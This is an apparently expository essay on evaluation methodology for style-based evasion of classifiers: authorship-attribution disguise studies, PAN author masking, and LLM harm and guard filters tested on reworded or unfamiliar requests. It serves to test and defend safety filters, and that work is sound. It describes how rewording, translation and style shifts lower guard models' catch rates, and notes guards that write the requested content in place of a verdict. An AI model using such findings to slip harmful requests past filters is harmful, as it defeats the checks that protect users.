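| Essays | Writers | 5 candidates | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 21 | 48.9% | 36.6% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Obfuscated by hand | 27 | 29.4% | 14.0% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Imitating McCarthy | 17 | 34.5% | 21.5% | 19.4% | – |
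| Control, translated through Japanese | 21 | 34.8% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 19.6% |
| Control, translated through German | 21 | 38.9% | 26.5% | 23.6% | 22.6% |
| Control, through German and Japanese | 21 | 39.7% | 28.9% | 25.1% | 23.6% |
| Random guessing | | 20.0% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 5.0% |

The surprising results are in the control row. These writers were not hiding anything, yet with ten candidates the classifier got nearly two-thirds of their essays wrong. With 20 candidates it was right 30 percent of the time, whereas cross-validation on the 2012 writers had given 82 percent with 40 candidates. Disguise did not cause this gap of more than 50 points, though its exact size is uncertain because the two figures come from different people.

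With ten candidate authors, obfuscation lowered accuracy by 22.6 points relative to the control group, imitation by 15.1 and translation through Japanese by 13.0. All three methods worked, but the two manual ones, obfuscation and imitation, had far less effect than the 2012 figures had suggested. Those figures showed accuracy falling from over 80 percent to almost nothing, but much of that drop had nothing to do with disguise. Translation, which lowered accuracy by 15 to 19 points in 2012, therefore looks stronger relative to the manual methods than it did then.

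### What the first baseline measured

Cross-validation tests a classifier on passages from the same body of material it was trained on. In the 2012 experiment, the typical writer submitted five documents, which yielded about 13 passages, so for most test passages, the training data probably included others from the same document. If someone had submitted a term paper on nursing, the classifier could have matched one page of it to another without learning much about the writer. Among the 557 features, digits, capitals and common letter runs vary with a document's subject and format.

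This help disappears when the same person sits down to describe their street. The subject is new, and so is the genre. Even typing into a web form instead of a word processor may make a difference, according to earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite. The apparent effect of disguise in the 2012 experiment was therefore a sum:

cross-validation − disguised = (cross-validation − control) + (control − disguised)

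Only the second term on the right measures disguise. The first measures the effect of moving to a new task, which can't be subtracted without a control group. One effect of the task was already visible in 2012. The imitations contained more personal pronouns than the writers' normal prose, which Brennan and colleagues attributed to the instruction to write in the third person.

Other research supports this explanation. *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) reports that the accuracy of well-known attribution methods drops drastically on texts about new topics. Topics are also hard to keep apart, because two topics with different labels may share much of their content, a problem that *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) calls topic leakage. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) used parallel translations of the Bible to vary how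 much content the style classes shared. Classifiers trained on classes with little shared content performed worse when content no longer indicated the style.

A related control is to give the classifier only the topic. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, did this with 34 recent papers on language processing and Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. Given the full text, the model named one of a paper's authors 76 percent of the time. They then gave it only the title and abstract and asked it to name two people who work on the problem, not who wrote the paper. It still named a co-author for 53 percent of the papers. With five keywords, the figure was 12 percent. Much of a model's apparent ability to recognize writers may come from knowing who works on which topics.

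### How much weight the replication can bear

Wang and colleagues report that every treatment differed from the control with a p-value below 0.001, and that one effect reached 6.89 standard deviations. Those statistics greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. The tests treated the 1,000 random sets of candidates as separate observations, but only 21 different sets of 20 people can be drawn from a group of 21, so the same people appear again and again.

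The independent units are the writers, and there were few. With 20 candidates, 30.2 percent of the control group is about six essays and 4.3 percent of the obfuscation group is about one, so no conclusion should rest on 4.3 being below the 5 percent expected by chance. A rough 95 percent interval that treats each writer as one observation puts the effect of obfuscation between 5 and 47 percentage points. The same calculation for imitation with 15 candidates gives about −15 to 40, so the experiment can't rule out that imitating McCarthy had no effect.

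The replication also reversed the ranking of the two manual methods. In 2012, imitation had fooled the support vector machine more often than obfuscation. Wang and colleagues suggest that individual skill varies, and that McCarthy may be easier to imitate in a narrative of a day than in a description of a neighborhood. Both explanations are plausible, but with 27 writers in one group and 17 in the other, chance is enough to explain the reversal.

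Unlike the manual tests, the translation test compares the same 21 essays before and after the change, so differences between writers cancel out. Even so, translation through Japanese lowered accuracy with 20 candidate authors by 10.6 points, which is only about two essays.

The control group's main finding, that a new task alone greatly reduces accuracy, is better supported, since the gap is so large and other research has found the same. How well any of these disguises would work now is uncertain. Desai and colleagues found that current language models can often name a prolific writer from a single text, and that paraphrasing the text with an AI system gives only partial protection.

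### The same design for a harm classifier

Suppose a tester has a language model rewrite harmful requests from a benchmark in a distinctive style, then reports how many fewer the classifier catches. This repeats the mistake of 2012. Besides their style, the rewritten requests have different words, probably a different length, and patterns typical of the model that wrote them. Any paraphrase would have some of these differences.

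The control is a neutral paraphrase, a rewording in plain style by the same rewriter. The test then goes as follows.

1. Collect harmful items and harmless ones, on similar subjects where possible.
2. Have one rewriter produce a neutral paraphrase and a stylistic rewrite of every item, of about equal length. Discard any that changed the meaning, which takes a separate check.
3. Run the original, the paraphrase and the rewrite through the classifier at the same threshold. Run the original again with a trivial change, such as an extra space.
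4. For each version, record the share of harmful items that the classifier catches and the share of harmless items that it flags.

This test doesn't need a randomly assigned control group, because each item is its own control. A tester who tries several styles but can test only one per item should still assign the styles at random. Otherwise, an apparent difference between styles may really be a difference between items.

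A news article stays true or false however it is worded, so a fake news detector's verdict, like a harm classifier's, should not depend on style. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) had three language models classify articles from three datasets as real or fake, using the originals and four rewrites of each, two in a sober style and two in a sensational or emotional one. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the sober rewrites did little damage. The gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy grew by at most 0.10, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. With the sensational and emotional rewrites, the gap grew by at least 0.22, and accuracy fell to between 58 and 83 percent of its original value. Without the sober rewrites as a control, Singh and colleagues could not have told whether the style or the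 rewording caused the damage.

They point out that one control is still missing. Sensational prose may be further from the models' training data, in which case the models would do worse at any task on those articles. Testing them on a different task with the same rewrites, such as identifying the topic, would check this. The builder of a harm classifier can do the same. If a topic classifier also fails on the stylistic rewrites, the texts are probably hard to classify in general, and the harm classifier's failure is weaker evidence that it relies on style. All the rewrites also came from a single model, GPT-3.5, whose sensational prose may be unusually uniform, so this kind of test is worth repeating with a second rewriter.

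The test includes harmless items because a single accuracy figure can hide which errors a classifier made. In a separate test, Singh and colleagues used rewrites that disguised fake news as the work of reputable outlets and real news as the work of tabloids. Under the most damaging set of rewrites, accuracy fell below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without separate figures for real and fake articles, they could not tell whether the models had mislabeled both kinds or mostly labeled disguised fakes as real. The distinction matters for a harm filter because blocking harmless text and missing harmful text have different consequences.

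### Placebos

The extra space in step 3 serves as a placebo, because some classifiers produce different outputs for the same text on different runs, and some change their output after edits that no reader would notice.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guard models that judge the actions of AI agents. They reworded the user's instruction in six ways in English without changing the action or its correct label. As a placebo, they changed only the spaces. One model, gpt-oss-120b, changed 14.9 percent of its verdicts when a person had paraphrased the instruction and 12.7 percent when only the spaces differed, so the paraphrase accounts for about two percentage points. Demirkiran and Ernstberger subtracted the placebo rate from every result, and they ran the models hosted by outside providers three times each to measure how inconsistent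 their verdicts were.

Gemini 3.8 Flash did not change its verdict under any rewording of the user's instruction. When the researchers removed the instruction altogether, the model still gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. It was basing its verdicts on the rest of the record, so its perfect score doesn't measure how well it understands reworded instructions. This can happen with any classifier that reads the conversation or the answer as well as the request, but not with an input filter that sees only the request. A tester can check for it by deleting the rewritten part and seeing whether the verdicts change.

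### Flip rate and loss due to style

Two numbers summarize the results. The first is the label flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one rewording with the same meaning changes the classifier's label. For n texts, where text i has the original wording xᵢ and the rewordings xᵢ₁ to xᵢₖ,

label flip rate = (number of texts i with label(xᵢⱼ) ≠ label(xᵢ) for at least one j) / n

Pinneri and Louizos count flips of confident verdicts separately. They treat a safety score as confident if it is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75.

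The flip rate depends heavily on k, the number of rewordings. If each rewording had an independent 5 percent chance of changing the label, the flip rate would be 5 percent with one rewording and about 40 percent with ten. Real rewordings of the same text tend to succeed or fail together, so the rate grows more slowly, but it is still hard to interpret without k. Demirkiran and Ernstberger instead use "flip rate" for the share of individual comparisons in which the verdict changed, which does not grow with k.

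A flip rate also doesn't account for which label was right. A classifier that calls everything harmless has a flip rate of zero. The rate counts changes in both directions, including those where the classifier catches a harmful request after rewording that it had missed before.

The second number, the loss due to style, does use the correct labels. It is the share of harmful items caught in neutral paraphrase minus the share caught in the stylistic rewrite. Together with the loss from rewording, it makes up the whole drop:

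original − stylistic = (original − neutral) + (neutral − stylistic)

In a hypothetical example, a classifier catches 92 percent of harmful requests in their original wording, 80 percent of the neutral paraphrases and 55 percent of the stylistic rewrites. Rewording alone accounts for 12 of the 37 percentage points lost, and style accounts for the other 25. A tester who skipped the neutral paraphrases would have attributed all 37 points to style, overstating its effect by almost half.

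The accuracy of the split depends on how neutral the neutral paraphrase is. If the rewriter's plain style is rather formal, the 12 points will include some of the effect of formality. Some of the 12 points may also come from the benchmark's exact wording having been in the classifier's training data, which is itself a problem.

The harmless items help to interpret the 25. Suppose the classifier flags 6 percent of harmless neutral paraphrases. If it flags only 2 percent of the harmless stylistic rewrites, the style is lowering scores for harmful and harmless texts alike, and a lower threshold might recover some of the loss. If it flags 18 percent of them, it is missing more harmful texts and also flagging more harmless ones, and no single threshold can fix both problems.

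### Putting an interval around the difference

Suppose the invented figures come from 400 harmful requests, of which the classifier catches 320 in neutral paraphrase and 220 in the stylistic rewrite. Treating these as results from two unrelated samples would waste information, because both versions come from the same requests, and a request that is easy to catch in one version is often easy to catch in the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference between the two results for each request.

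With yes-or-no labels, the calculation needs only the items on which the two versions disagree. Let b be the number that the classifier catches in neutral paraphrase and misses in the stylistic rewrite, and c the number for which the reverse holds. Then

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If b is 120 and c is 20, the difference is 100/400, or 25 points. The standard error is √(140 − 25)/400, or 2.7 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 20 to 30 points. Treating the versions as unrelated samples would have given an interval of about 19 to 31 points.

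The loss from rewording is calculated the same way. If, out of 400 requests, the classifier catches 60 only in the original and 12 only in the neutral paraphrase, the loss is 12 percentage points, with an interval from 8 to 16. The flip rate is 72 out of 400, or 18 percent. It is higher than the loss because it adds the 12 requests caught only in the paraphrase instead of subtracting them.

These intervals rely on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for fewer than a few hundred items. That paper recommends a Bayesian interval for paired results. Tango's interval, described in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, is another option. To test only whether there is any difference, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's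 test. The test calculates how often fair coin tosses would split the disagreements at least as unevenly as the data do, giving half weight to the exact split observed. If the versions disagree on ten items and nine of those go against the stylistic rewrite, the mid-p value is 0.012.

A larger error comes from counting rewrites as if they were items. Ten rewrites of each of 40 requests make 400 texts, but they are still only 40 requests. In one of Miller's examples, a reading test with many questions on each passage, ignoring the grouping made the standard error three times too small. The simplest remedy is to calculate one difference dᵢ for each request, the share of its neutral paraphrases caught minus the share of its stylistic rewrites caught, and then use

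standard error = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

where d̄ is the average difference and n is the number of requests, here 40.

It is easy to group the data wrongly when calculating intervals. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had 1,220 agent actions from 589 sequences, and they calculated their intervals by sequence. But they had reworded the instructions, and there were only 58 of those, so their intervals are probably too narrow, as they acknowledge. Translating a single instruction into Turkish raised the share of its 26 actions that one guard model blocked from 12 percent to 92 percent.

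To claim robustness, a builder needs to choose the largest acceptable loss before the test and then show that the whole interval lies below it. An interval that includes zero is not enough, because a small enough test will nearly always produce one. Medical researchers use the same method to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one. If a builder will accept a loss due to style of up to 5 points, the true loss is zero, and results for the two versions differ on 10 percent of items, the test needs about 315 harmful requests to have an 80 percent chance of success. If results differ on 20 percent of items, it needs about 630.

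## Checking that the rewritten text keeps its meaning

An evasion counts only if the rewritten text keeps the original's meaning, so someone has to check that it does. Without that check, a program that replaced every harmful request with a weather report would give a harm classifier a reported miss rate of 100 percent, even though the classifier would be right every time.

### The PAN author-masking tasks

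From 2016 to 2018, the PAN competitions included a task called author masking. Each entry was a program that received a text, along with other writing by the same author, and had to rewrite the text so that an authorship verifier would no longer match the two. PAN considered a program safe if forensic analysis did not reveal the author of the rewritten text, sound if the text kept its meaning, and sensible if the text read well enough not to attract attention. A program that returns the text unchanged is sound and sensible but not safe.

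Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues (2018), in *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018*, compared all seven entries from the three years. They measured safety automatically, with 464 texts and 44 verifiers. In earlier years they had averaged the share of each verifier's correct "same author" verdicts that the rewriting reversed. That was too generous, because a bad verifier might have only two correct verdicts, and reversing one of them counted as 50 percent. The new score awards points for each reversed verdict:

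points = effectiveness × coverage × unambiguity

Effectiveness is twice the verifier's accuracy minus one, so fooling a verifier that does no better than guessing earns the obfuscator no points. Coverage is lower for a verifier that makes the same errors as others. Unambiguity is higher when more verifiers identified the author correctly before the rewriting. The obfuscator loses points when its rewriting corrects a wrong verdict. A tester of harm filters could score evasions in a similar way, since getting a borderline request past a poor filter proves little.

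For the other two criteria, a human assessor read three rewritten texts from each program. The assessor first graded how well they read, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (fail), without knowing which program had written them, and then compared them with the originals.

| Program | Safety, as share of a perfect score | Reads well (1 is best) | Keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence simplification (DS-PAN, 2017) | 43% | 2–3 | Incorrect |
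| Aggressive word and sentence edits (2016) | 43% | 4 | Incorrect |
| Edits guided by the author's habits (2018) | 32% | 3 | Passable |
| Machine translation (2016) | 27% | 5 | Incorrect |
| Neural rewriting (2017) | 27% | 4 | Incorrect |
| Synonym replacement (2016) | 19% | 2 | Correct to passable |
| Twenty cautious rules (2018) | 10% | 1–2 | Passable |

No program did well on all three. Potthast and colleagues concluded that some obfuscators are fairly safe but damage the text, while others preserve the text but offer little protection. The "passable" rating in the third row is an average of one text the program got wrong, one that was passable, and one it had hardly changed, so it doesn't show that the program found a compromise. Even the cautious rules damaged texts by moving whole paragraphs into odd places.

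DS-PAN's texts read fairly well but had the wrong meaning. A tester who uses a current language model as the rewriter should expect this kind of failure, because the output will nearly always be fluent and a reader who sees only the rewrite won't notice that anything is missing.

However, three texts per program is very little evidence. If only 37 percent of a program's texts were unsound, all three sampled texts would still be unsound about one time in twenty. The published accounts of DS-PAN also conflict. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) chose it for their experiments in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* and described it as one of the few programs to have earned "passable" and even "correct" judgments for soundness.

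### Why overlap scores mislead

Reading is slow, so researchers often use an automatic score instead. METEOR, the score that guides Mutant-X, came from research on machine translation. It pairs up words in the two texts that are identical, share a stem or are synonyms. Let P be the share of the rewrite's words that have a partner in the original, and R the share of the original's words that have a partner in the rewrite. If there are m pairs, and they fall into c unbroken runs of words in the same order, then

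METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − ½(c/m)³)

The first factor rewards shared words, mostly by way of R, and the second penalizes scrambled order.

For example, one sentence in the text that Wang translated into German and back originally described Google Glass as largely a monopoly "due to it being a one of a kind product at launch". The translation reads "because it was an asing product at launch". "Asing" is not a word, and the reason for the monopoly is gone, yet Wang describes the two passages as equivalent in meaning. If only identical words count as matches, 13 of the 17 words in the new sentence match words in the 22-word original, in four runs. P is therefore 0.76 and R is 0.59, and the score is about 0.60. Zhai and colleagues report average scores of 0.46 for texts rewritten by Mutant-X and 0.38 for DS-PAN, so 0.60 is good by the usual standard of this research.

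METEOR can also score a rewrite that reverses the meaning above one that keeps it. Deleting the first two words of the invented sentence "Do not leave the dog in the car" reverses the instruction, but the result scores 0.77. "Never keep the dog inside a parked car" is a fair paraphrase and scores 0.32 if only identical words count. A tester who discarded rewrites scoring below 0.5 would keep the reversal and lose the paraphrase.

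In *Evaluating Safety, Soundness and Sensibleness of Obfuscation Systems* (2016), Liebeck, Modaresi and Conrad compared automatic scores with human ones on that year's three entries. They used a different overlap score, from 0 to 5. It matches each word to its closest counterpart in the other text, gives full credit for the same word or a close synonym and less for a looser match, and averages the results. It ignores word order, so "the postman bit the dog" is a perfect match for "the dog bit the postman". Three annotators also rated 60 passages from each program for comprehensibility, from 0 to 2.

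| Program (2016) | Overlap score, out of 5 | Comprehensibility, out of 2 | PAN assessor on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | 4.87 | 1.94 | Correct to passable |
| Aggressive edits | 4.48 | 1.20 | Incorrect |
| Machine translation | 4.04 | 0.57 | Incorrect |

The automatic score ranks the programs in the same order as the annotators do, so it carries some information, but its absolute values are misleading. The translation program's average of 4.04 out of 5 suggests a slightly loose paraphrase, yet one of its sentences contains the words "Once the Mitbürgers unschön is faint, odor street, on the village", with German words left over from the translation. That average covers all of the program's output, though, and this sentence may have scored lower than most.

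PAN's *Obfuscation Evaluation 2018* (2018) invited researchers to devise better measures of all three criteria. That year, Potthast and colleagues judged that the available technology was not yet mature enough to replace manual inspection easily. A year later, the survey *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* found that no automatic method of changing style reliably preserved meaning, and recommended ruling out drastic changes of meaning.

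### Judging evasion and content together

*A Multifaceted Framework to Evaluate Evasion, Content Preservation, and Misattribution* (Altakrori, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) argues that evaluators overstate what an obfuscator can do unless they test it against competitive identification methods in realistic settings. It also calls for results on content preservation that a user of the tool can interpret. Alice, the employee with the anonymous letter, can't tell from a METEOR score of 0.46 whether the letter still contains her complaint about unpaid overtime.

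Their third concern is misattribution. When an attribution classifier fails to identify Alice, it attributes her letter to one of her colleagues. If these errors are spread across the whole staff, Bob learns nothing, but if the classifier keeps choosing the same colleague, that person may lose their job over a letter they didn't write. Two obfuscators with identical evasion rates can differ greatly in how evenly they spread these errors.

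Some harm classifiers have several categories, and rewriting a request can move it into a milder one. A simple miss rate excludes this error because the filter still flagged the request, but the operator may only log a request that should have been blocked. The tester should record which label replaced the correct one.

### How lost meaning inflates a miss rate

Rewriting can change the content of a harmful request in two ways that matter for the test. It can remove the harmful part, for instance by turning a request for instructions into a general question about the subject, which a filter should pass. It can also add a task. A rewriter asked to put a request into verse may add a request that the answer be in verse too, and the filter's result then reflects a change in content as well as style.

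When a rewrite no longer asks for anything harmful, counting the filter's pass as a miss overstates the miss rate. Suppose a tester rewrites 400 harmful requests and the filter passes 120 of them, for a reported miss rate of 30 percent. If 60 of the rewrites (15 percent) are no longer harmful and the filter passes all of them, only the other 60 passes are misses. Those come from the 340 requests that are still harmful, so the true miss rate is 17.6 percent.

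In general, if r is the share of rewrites that lost the harmful meaning, u the share of those that the filter passes, and t the true miss rate, then

reported miss rate = (1 − r)t + ru

and therefore

t = (reported miss rate − ru) / (1 − r).

The relative error is larger for better filters. With r at 15 percent and u at 100 percent, a filter that misses 5 percent of harmful requests has a reported miss rate of 19 percent, and one that misses none has a reported miss rate of 15 percent.

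Comparing a stylistic rewrite with a neutral paraphrase removes this error only if both lose meaning equally often, and rewriting in a marked style probably loses it more often. In the earlier invented example, the classifier caught 80 percent of the neutral paraphrases and 55 percent of the stylistic rewrites, a 25-point loss due to style. Suppose 5 percent of the paraphrases and 15 percent of the rewrites had lost the harmful request, and the classifier flagged none of them. Excluding those texts, the catch rates are 84.2 and 64.7 percent, and the loss is 19.5 points. In a real test, if either version of an item has lost its meaning, the tester should drop both versions so that the pairs stay matched.

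Harmless items need the same check, because a careless rewriter can turn an innocent question into one that a filter ought to flag.

### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. Language models trained to detect entailment can screen thousands of pairs with little compute, but the direction of the test matters. *Overview of PAN'17* (Potthast, Rangel and colleagues, 2017) defines a sound rewrite as one that the original entails. Taken literally, this allows a rewrite to leave things out, since a text entails any part of what it states. A rewritten request could therefore pass even if it dropped the harmful part of the original.

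Requiring entailment in both directions closes that gap. Entailment holds between statements, so the tester first has to convert each request into one, such as "The writer wants to know how to descale a kettle with vinegar". If the rewrite drops "with vinegar", the original still entails the rewrite, but the rewrite no longer entails the original. If the rewrite adds a request for a shopping list, the rewrite still entails the original, but the original no longer entails the rewrite.

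An entailment model can fail on unusual prose. If it rejects faithful rewrites because their wording differs greatly from the original, it removes the texts that are likely to be hardest for the harm classifier, which then looks more robust than it is. The miss rate is worth reporting before and after this screening, along with the number of rewrites discarded.

### Human review

People should read a sample of the rewrites, whatever the result of the automatic check. In the example above, they could read all 120 rewrites that the filter passed, where lost meaning distorts the results most, and a random sample of the 280 it caught. Reviewers should see the original and the rewrite side by side, without knowing whether the filter caught the rewrite. They could ask whether a full answer to the rewrite would give the writer everything a full answer to the original would, and whether it would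 give anything more.

Two reviewers per pair are better than one. Liebeck and colleagues found that their annotators mostly agreed on which passages were incomprehensible but agreed less on whether a passage was fully or only partly comprehensible. Reviewers will probably also disagree about rewrites that keep only part of a harmful request, so they need a written rule for these cases before they start.

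A sample of 100 is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure it precisely. If 15 of 100 randomly chosen rewrites have lost their meaning, the 95 percent interval for the true share runs from about 9 to 23 percent.

### Language-model judges and style

The other common method is to have a language model judge every pair. It can take in more context than an entailment model and follow the reviewers' written rule. But style may affect its judgments too, which is a problem here because the test varies style.

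*Know Thy Judge* (2025) examined models that judge whether an AI system's answers are harmful. On the same dataset, the share of harmful answers that a judge labeled harmless rose by as much as 24 percentage points when the style of the answers changed. Sensational rewrites also misled the language models in the fake news experiment by Singh and colleagues.

The tester is particularly likely to undercount the filter's misses when the judge is asked only whether the rewrite is still harmful. Such a judge is itself a harm classifier, and it may fail on the same texts as the filter. Suppose all 400 rewrites are faithful and the filter misses 120, but the judge wrongly labels 96 of the rewrites as harmless. If all 96 are among the filter's misses, the tester discards them and reports 24 misses out of 304, a miss rate of about 8 percent, when the true rate is 30 percent. Complete overlap is the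 worst case, but some overlap is likely if the judge and filter are built on the same language model.

Showing the judge both texts and asking whether they request the same thing makes the result depend less on how the judge recognizes harm. Using a judge from a different model family than the filter also helps. The judge should still be validated against human labels, on a set that includes faithful rewrites, rewrites that lost the request and rewrites that added a task, in every style the test uses.

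From these labels the tester can calculate how often the judge detects a real loss of meaning (d) and how often it reports a loss where there was none (e), then correct the share that it reports:

true share = (reported share − e) / (d − e)

If the judge flags 15 percent of rewrites as having lost meaning, and it detects 80 percent of real losses and wrongly flags 5 percent of faithful rewrites, the true share is 13.3 percent. But suppose those error rates were measured on plain prose, and the rewrites are in an ornate style, where the judge still detects 80 percent of real losses but wrongly flags 12 percent of faithful rewrites. The true share is then only 4.4 percent. A tester who had validated the judge only on plain prose would wrongly attribute many of the filter's misses to lost meaning.

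## Comparing a filter's scores on familiar and unfamiliar wording

Developers usually report a harm filter's performance on public benchmarks. The filter's training data may include the same texts or similar ones, so a filter that scores well may do worse on requests worded differently. Several evaluations since late 2025 have compared filters' scores on familiar and unfamiliar texts. Most found lower scores on the unfamiliar texts, but how much of the drop is due to wording is harder to determine.

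### Public prompts and new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly released guard models, most from Meta, Google, IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. The test set had 1,445 prompts, including 1,300 from public collections and 145 new ones that Young added. The public harmful prompts tend to be openly harmful, while many of the new ones give a plausible reason for asking.

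Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model on the public prompts, but its accuracy fell the most, from 91.0 percent to 33.8 percent. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell the least, by 6.5 percentage points. Young concludes that buyers should judge guards mainly by how well they generalize.

These gaps are partly an artifact of the share of harmless prompts in each set, because accuracy counts those prompts too. Harmless prompts made up 38.5 percent of the public set (500 prompts) but only 6.9 percent of the new one (10 prompts), so a filter that passed everything would score almost 32 points lower on the new set with no change in its behavior. The last column below removes this effect. It is calculated from Young's totals, and it gives a range because the totals don't determine how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model passed.

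| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Gap in points | Gap on harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 39 to 47 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
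| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

(The table omits the tenth model, a community version of LlamaGuard that caught only 4.5 percent of all harmful prompts.)

Qwen3Guard-8B's drop remains after the correction. It caught about 90 percent of the harmful public prompts and roughly a third of the harmful new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap nearly disappears, since it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Most of the models with small gaps already did poorly on the public prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half the harmful prompts in both sets and flagged a third of the harmless ones, which is not much better than chance. It caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard-8B, but Qwen3Guard-8B might have caught as many with a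 lower threshold and a similar false positive rate.

Young suspects that some developers trained their guards on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the data can't prove it. Differences in topic and difficulty could also explain the gap in scores, because the new prompts are not rewordings of the public ones. The 2012 authorship experiment had a similar problem, since the writing task changed along with the disguise. Separating these effects would require a neutral paraphrase of each prompt as a control.

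Some of the labels are also debatable, although Young's annotators agreed closely with one another. In one group of new prompts that the guards were supposed to block, a customer asks for a refund after the return period because of a death in the family. Classifying this request as harmless is arguably correct. With only 145 new prompts, each accuracy figure also has a margin of error of about 8 points.

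### Guards that answer the request

Two of the models sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it, a failure that Young calls "helpful mode". Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6 percent of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1 percent. When asked for an example of fake news for a journalism class, one guard wrote the article. Young identified these responses with an automatic search for long, conversational replies and checked only a sample by hand, so the percentages are approximate. The likely cause is that guards are often chat models with further training, and some prompts bring back the old chat behavior.

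Users do not normally see a guard's output, so the text itself may do no harm. The greater risk is in the software that reads the verdict. If that software blocks a request only when it finds the word "unsafe", a request can get through because the guard produced a conversational reply instead of a verdict.

A builder can rule this failure out by having the software compare only the model's scores for the two possible verdicts and take the higher one. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a guard that works this way. The guard can still choose the wrong verdict, but it can't write an article instead of giving one.

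A guard's accuracy can depend heavily on the instructions that accompany the prompt. Young tested five of the guards with seven instruction templates. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy stayed between 85.8 and 86.8 percent, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6 to 69.3 percent. Anyone comparing published scores for the same guard should therefore check that the testers used the same template.

### Newer tests of separate filters

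Oblakov and colleagues avoided one of the problems in Young's comparison by testing fifteen guards on the same Russian requests before and after altering them. They used eight kinds of alteration, most of them to spelling or individual characters. Twelve of the guards missed more harmful requests after the alterations, by 6 to 19 percentage points. The other three, all versions of Llama Guard, missed fewer harmful requests but flagged more harmless ones. Llama Guard 4's false positive rate rose from 7 to 24 percent. The alterations apparently made it more likely to flag requests in general, not better at recognizing harmful ones.

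A reader who looked only at the headline score would get the wrong impression of several guards. Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 score rose from 0.80 on the original requests to 0.89 on the altered ones, while its miss rate nearly doubled, from 8 to 15 percent, and its false positive rate rose from 3 to 5. The explanation is in the formula. If a filter catches c harmful texts, misses m and wrongly flags w harmless ones, then

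F1 = 2c / (2c + m + w)

w grows with the number of harmless texts in a test set, even if the false positive rate stays the same. About 43 percent of the altered requests were harmful, but the published rates imply that only 7 or 8 percent of the original ones were. With the original mix, Qwen3Guard-8B's score on the altered requests would have been about 0.69, a clear drop from 0.80. F1 scores are safe to compare only between test sets with the same share of harmful texts, whereas miss rates and false positive rates don't depend on that share.

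The same paper shows how a guard's developers can check whether a benchmark is familiar. Oblakov and colleagues searched their training data for the test items and found that at least 27.1 percent of one Russian test set overlapped with it. Their guard caught 99.9 percent of the attacks in that set, but the overlap means this figure deserves little weight. They also kept a separate set of 156 requests and 156 answers, which they used only once, after the model was final.

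A request can be unfamiliar in its topic as well as its wording. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) built six test sets from live traffic that got past a filter made by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Three sets contain familiar kinds of harmful request in an unfamiliar form. The other three contain ordinary prose on topics that the filter's training had not covered: false claims about territory, false claims about physical harm, and help with gambling. The table averages the F1 scores (out of 100) of open guards that had no special training for these sets.

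| Guard model | Six public benchmarks | New form | New topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.6 | 85.8 | 46.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.4 | 84.6 | 61.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 73.2 | 60.0 | 32.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 70.2 | 39.8 | 24.2 |
| Average of all eight guards | 76.3 | 65.3 | 36.3 |

The guards' scores fell far more on new topics than on new forms. Qwen3Guard-8B, whose score dropped 57 points on Young's new prompts, scored as well on the unfamiliar forms as on the public benchmarks, so unfamiliar wording alone is less likely to explain that drop.

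The comparison is rough because the share of harmful texts may differ between sets. Ming and colleagues chose these threats because Sangfor's filter had missed them, which probably makes the sets harder than typical traffic. Two guard families were designed mainly for English, while much of this material is Chinese. The set on territorial claims follows one jurisdiction's policy, so a guard built elsewhere may fail it while following its own policy. Without that set, the average for new topics rises to about 50, still well below the 65 for new forms.

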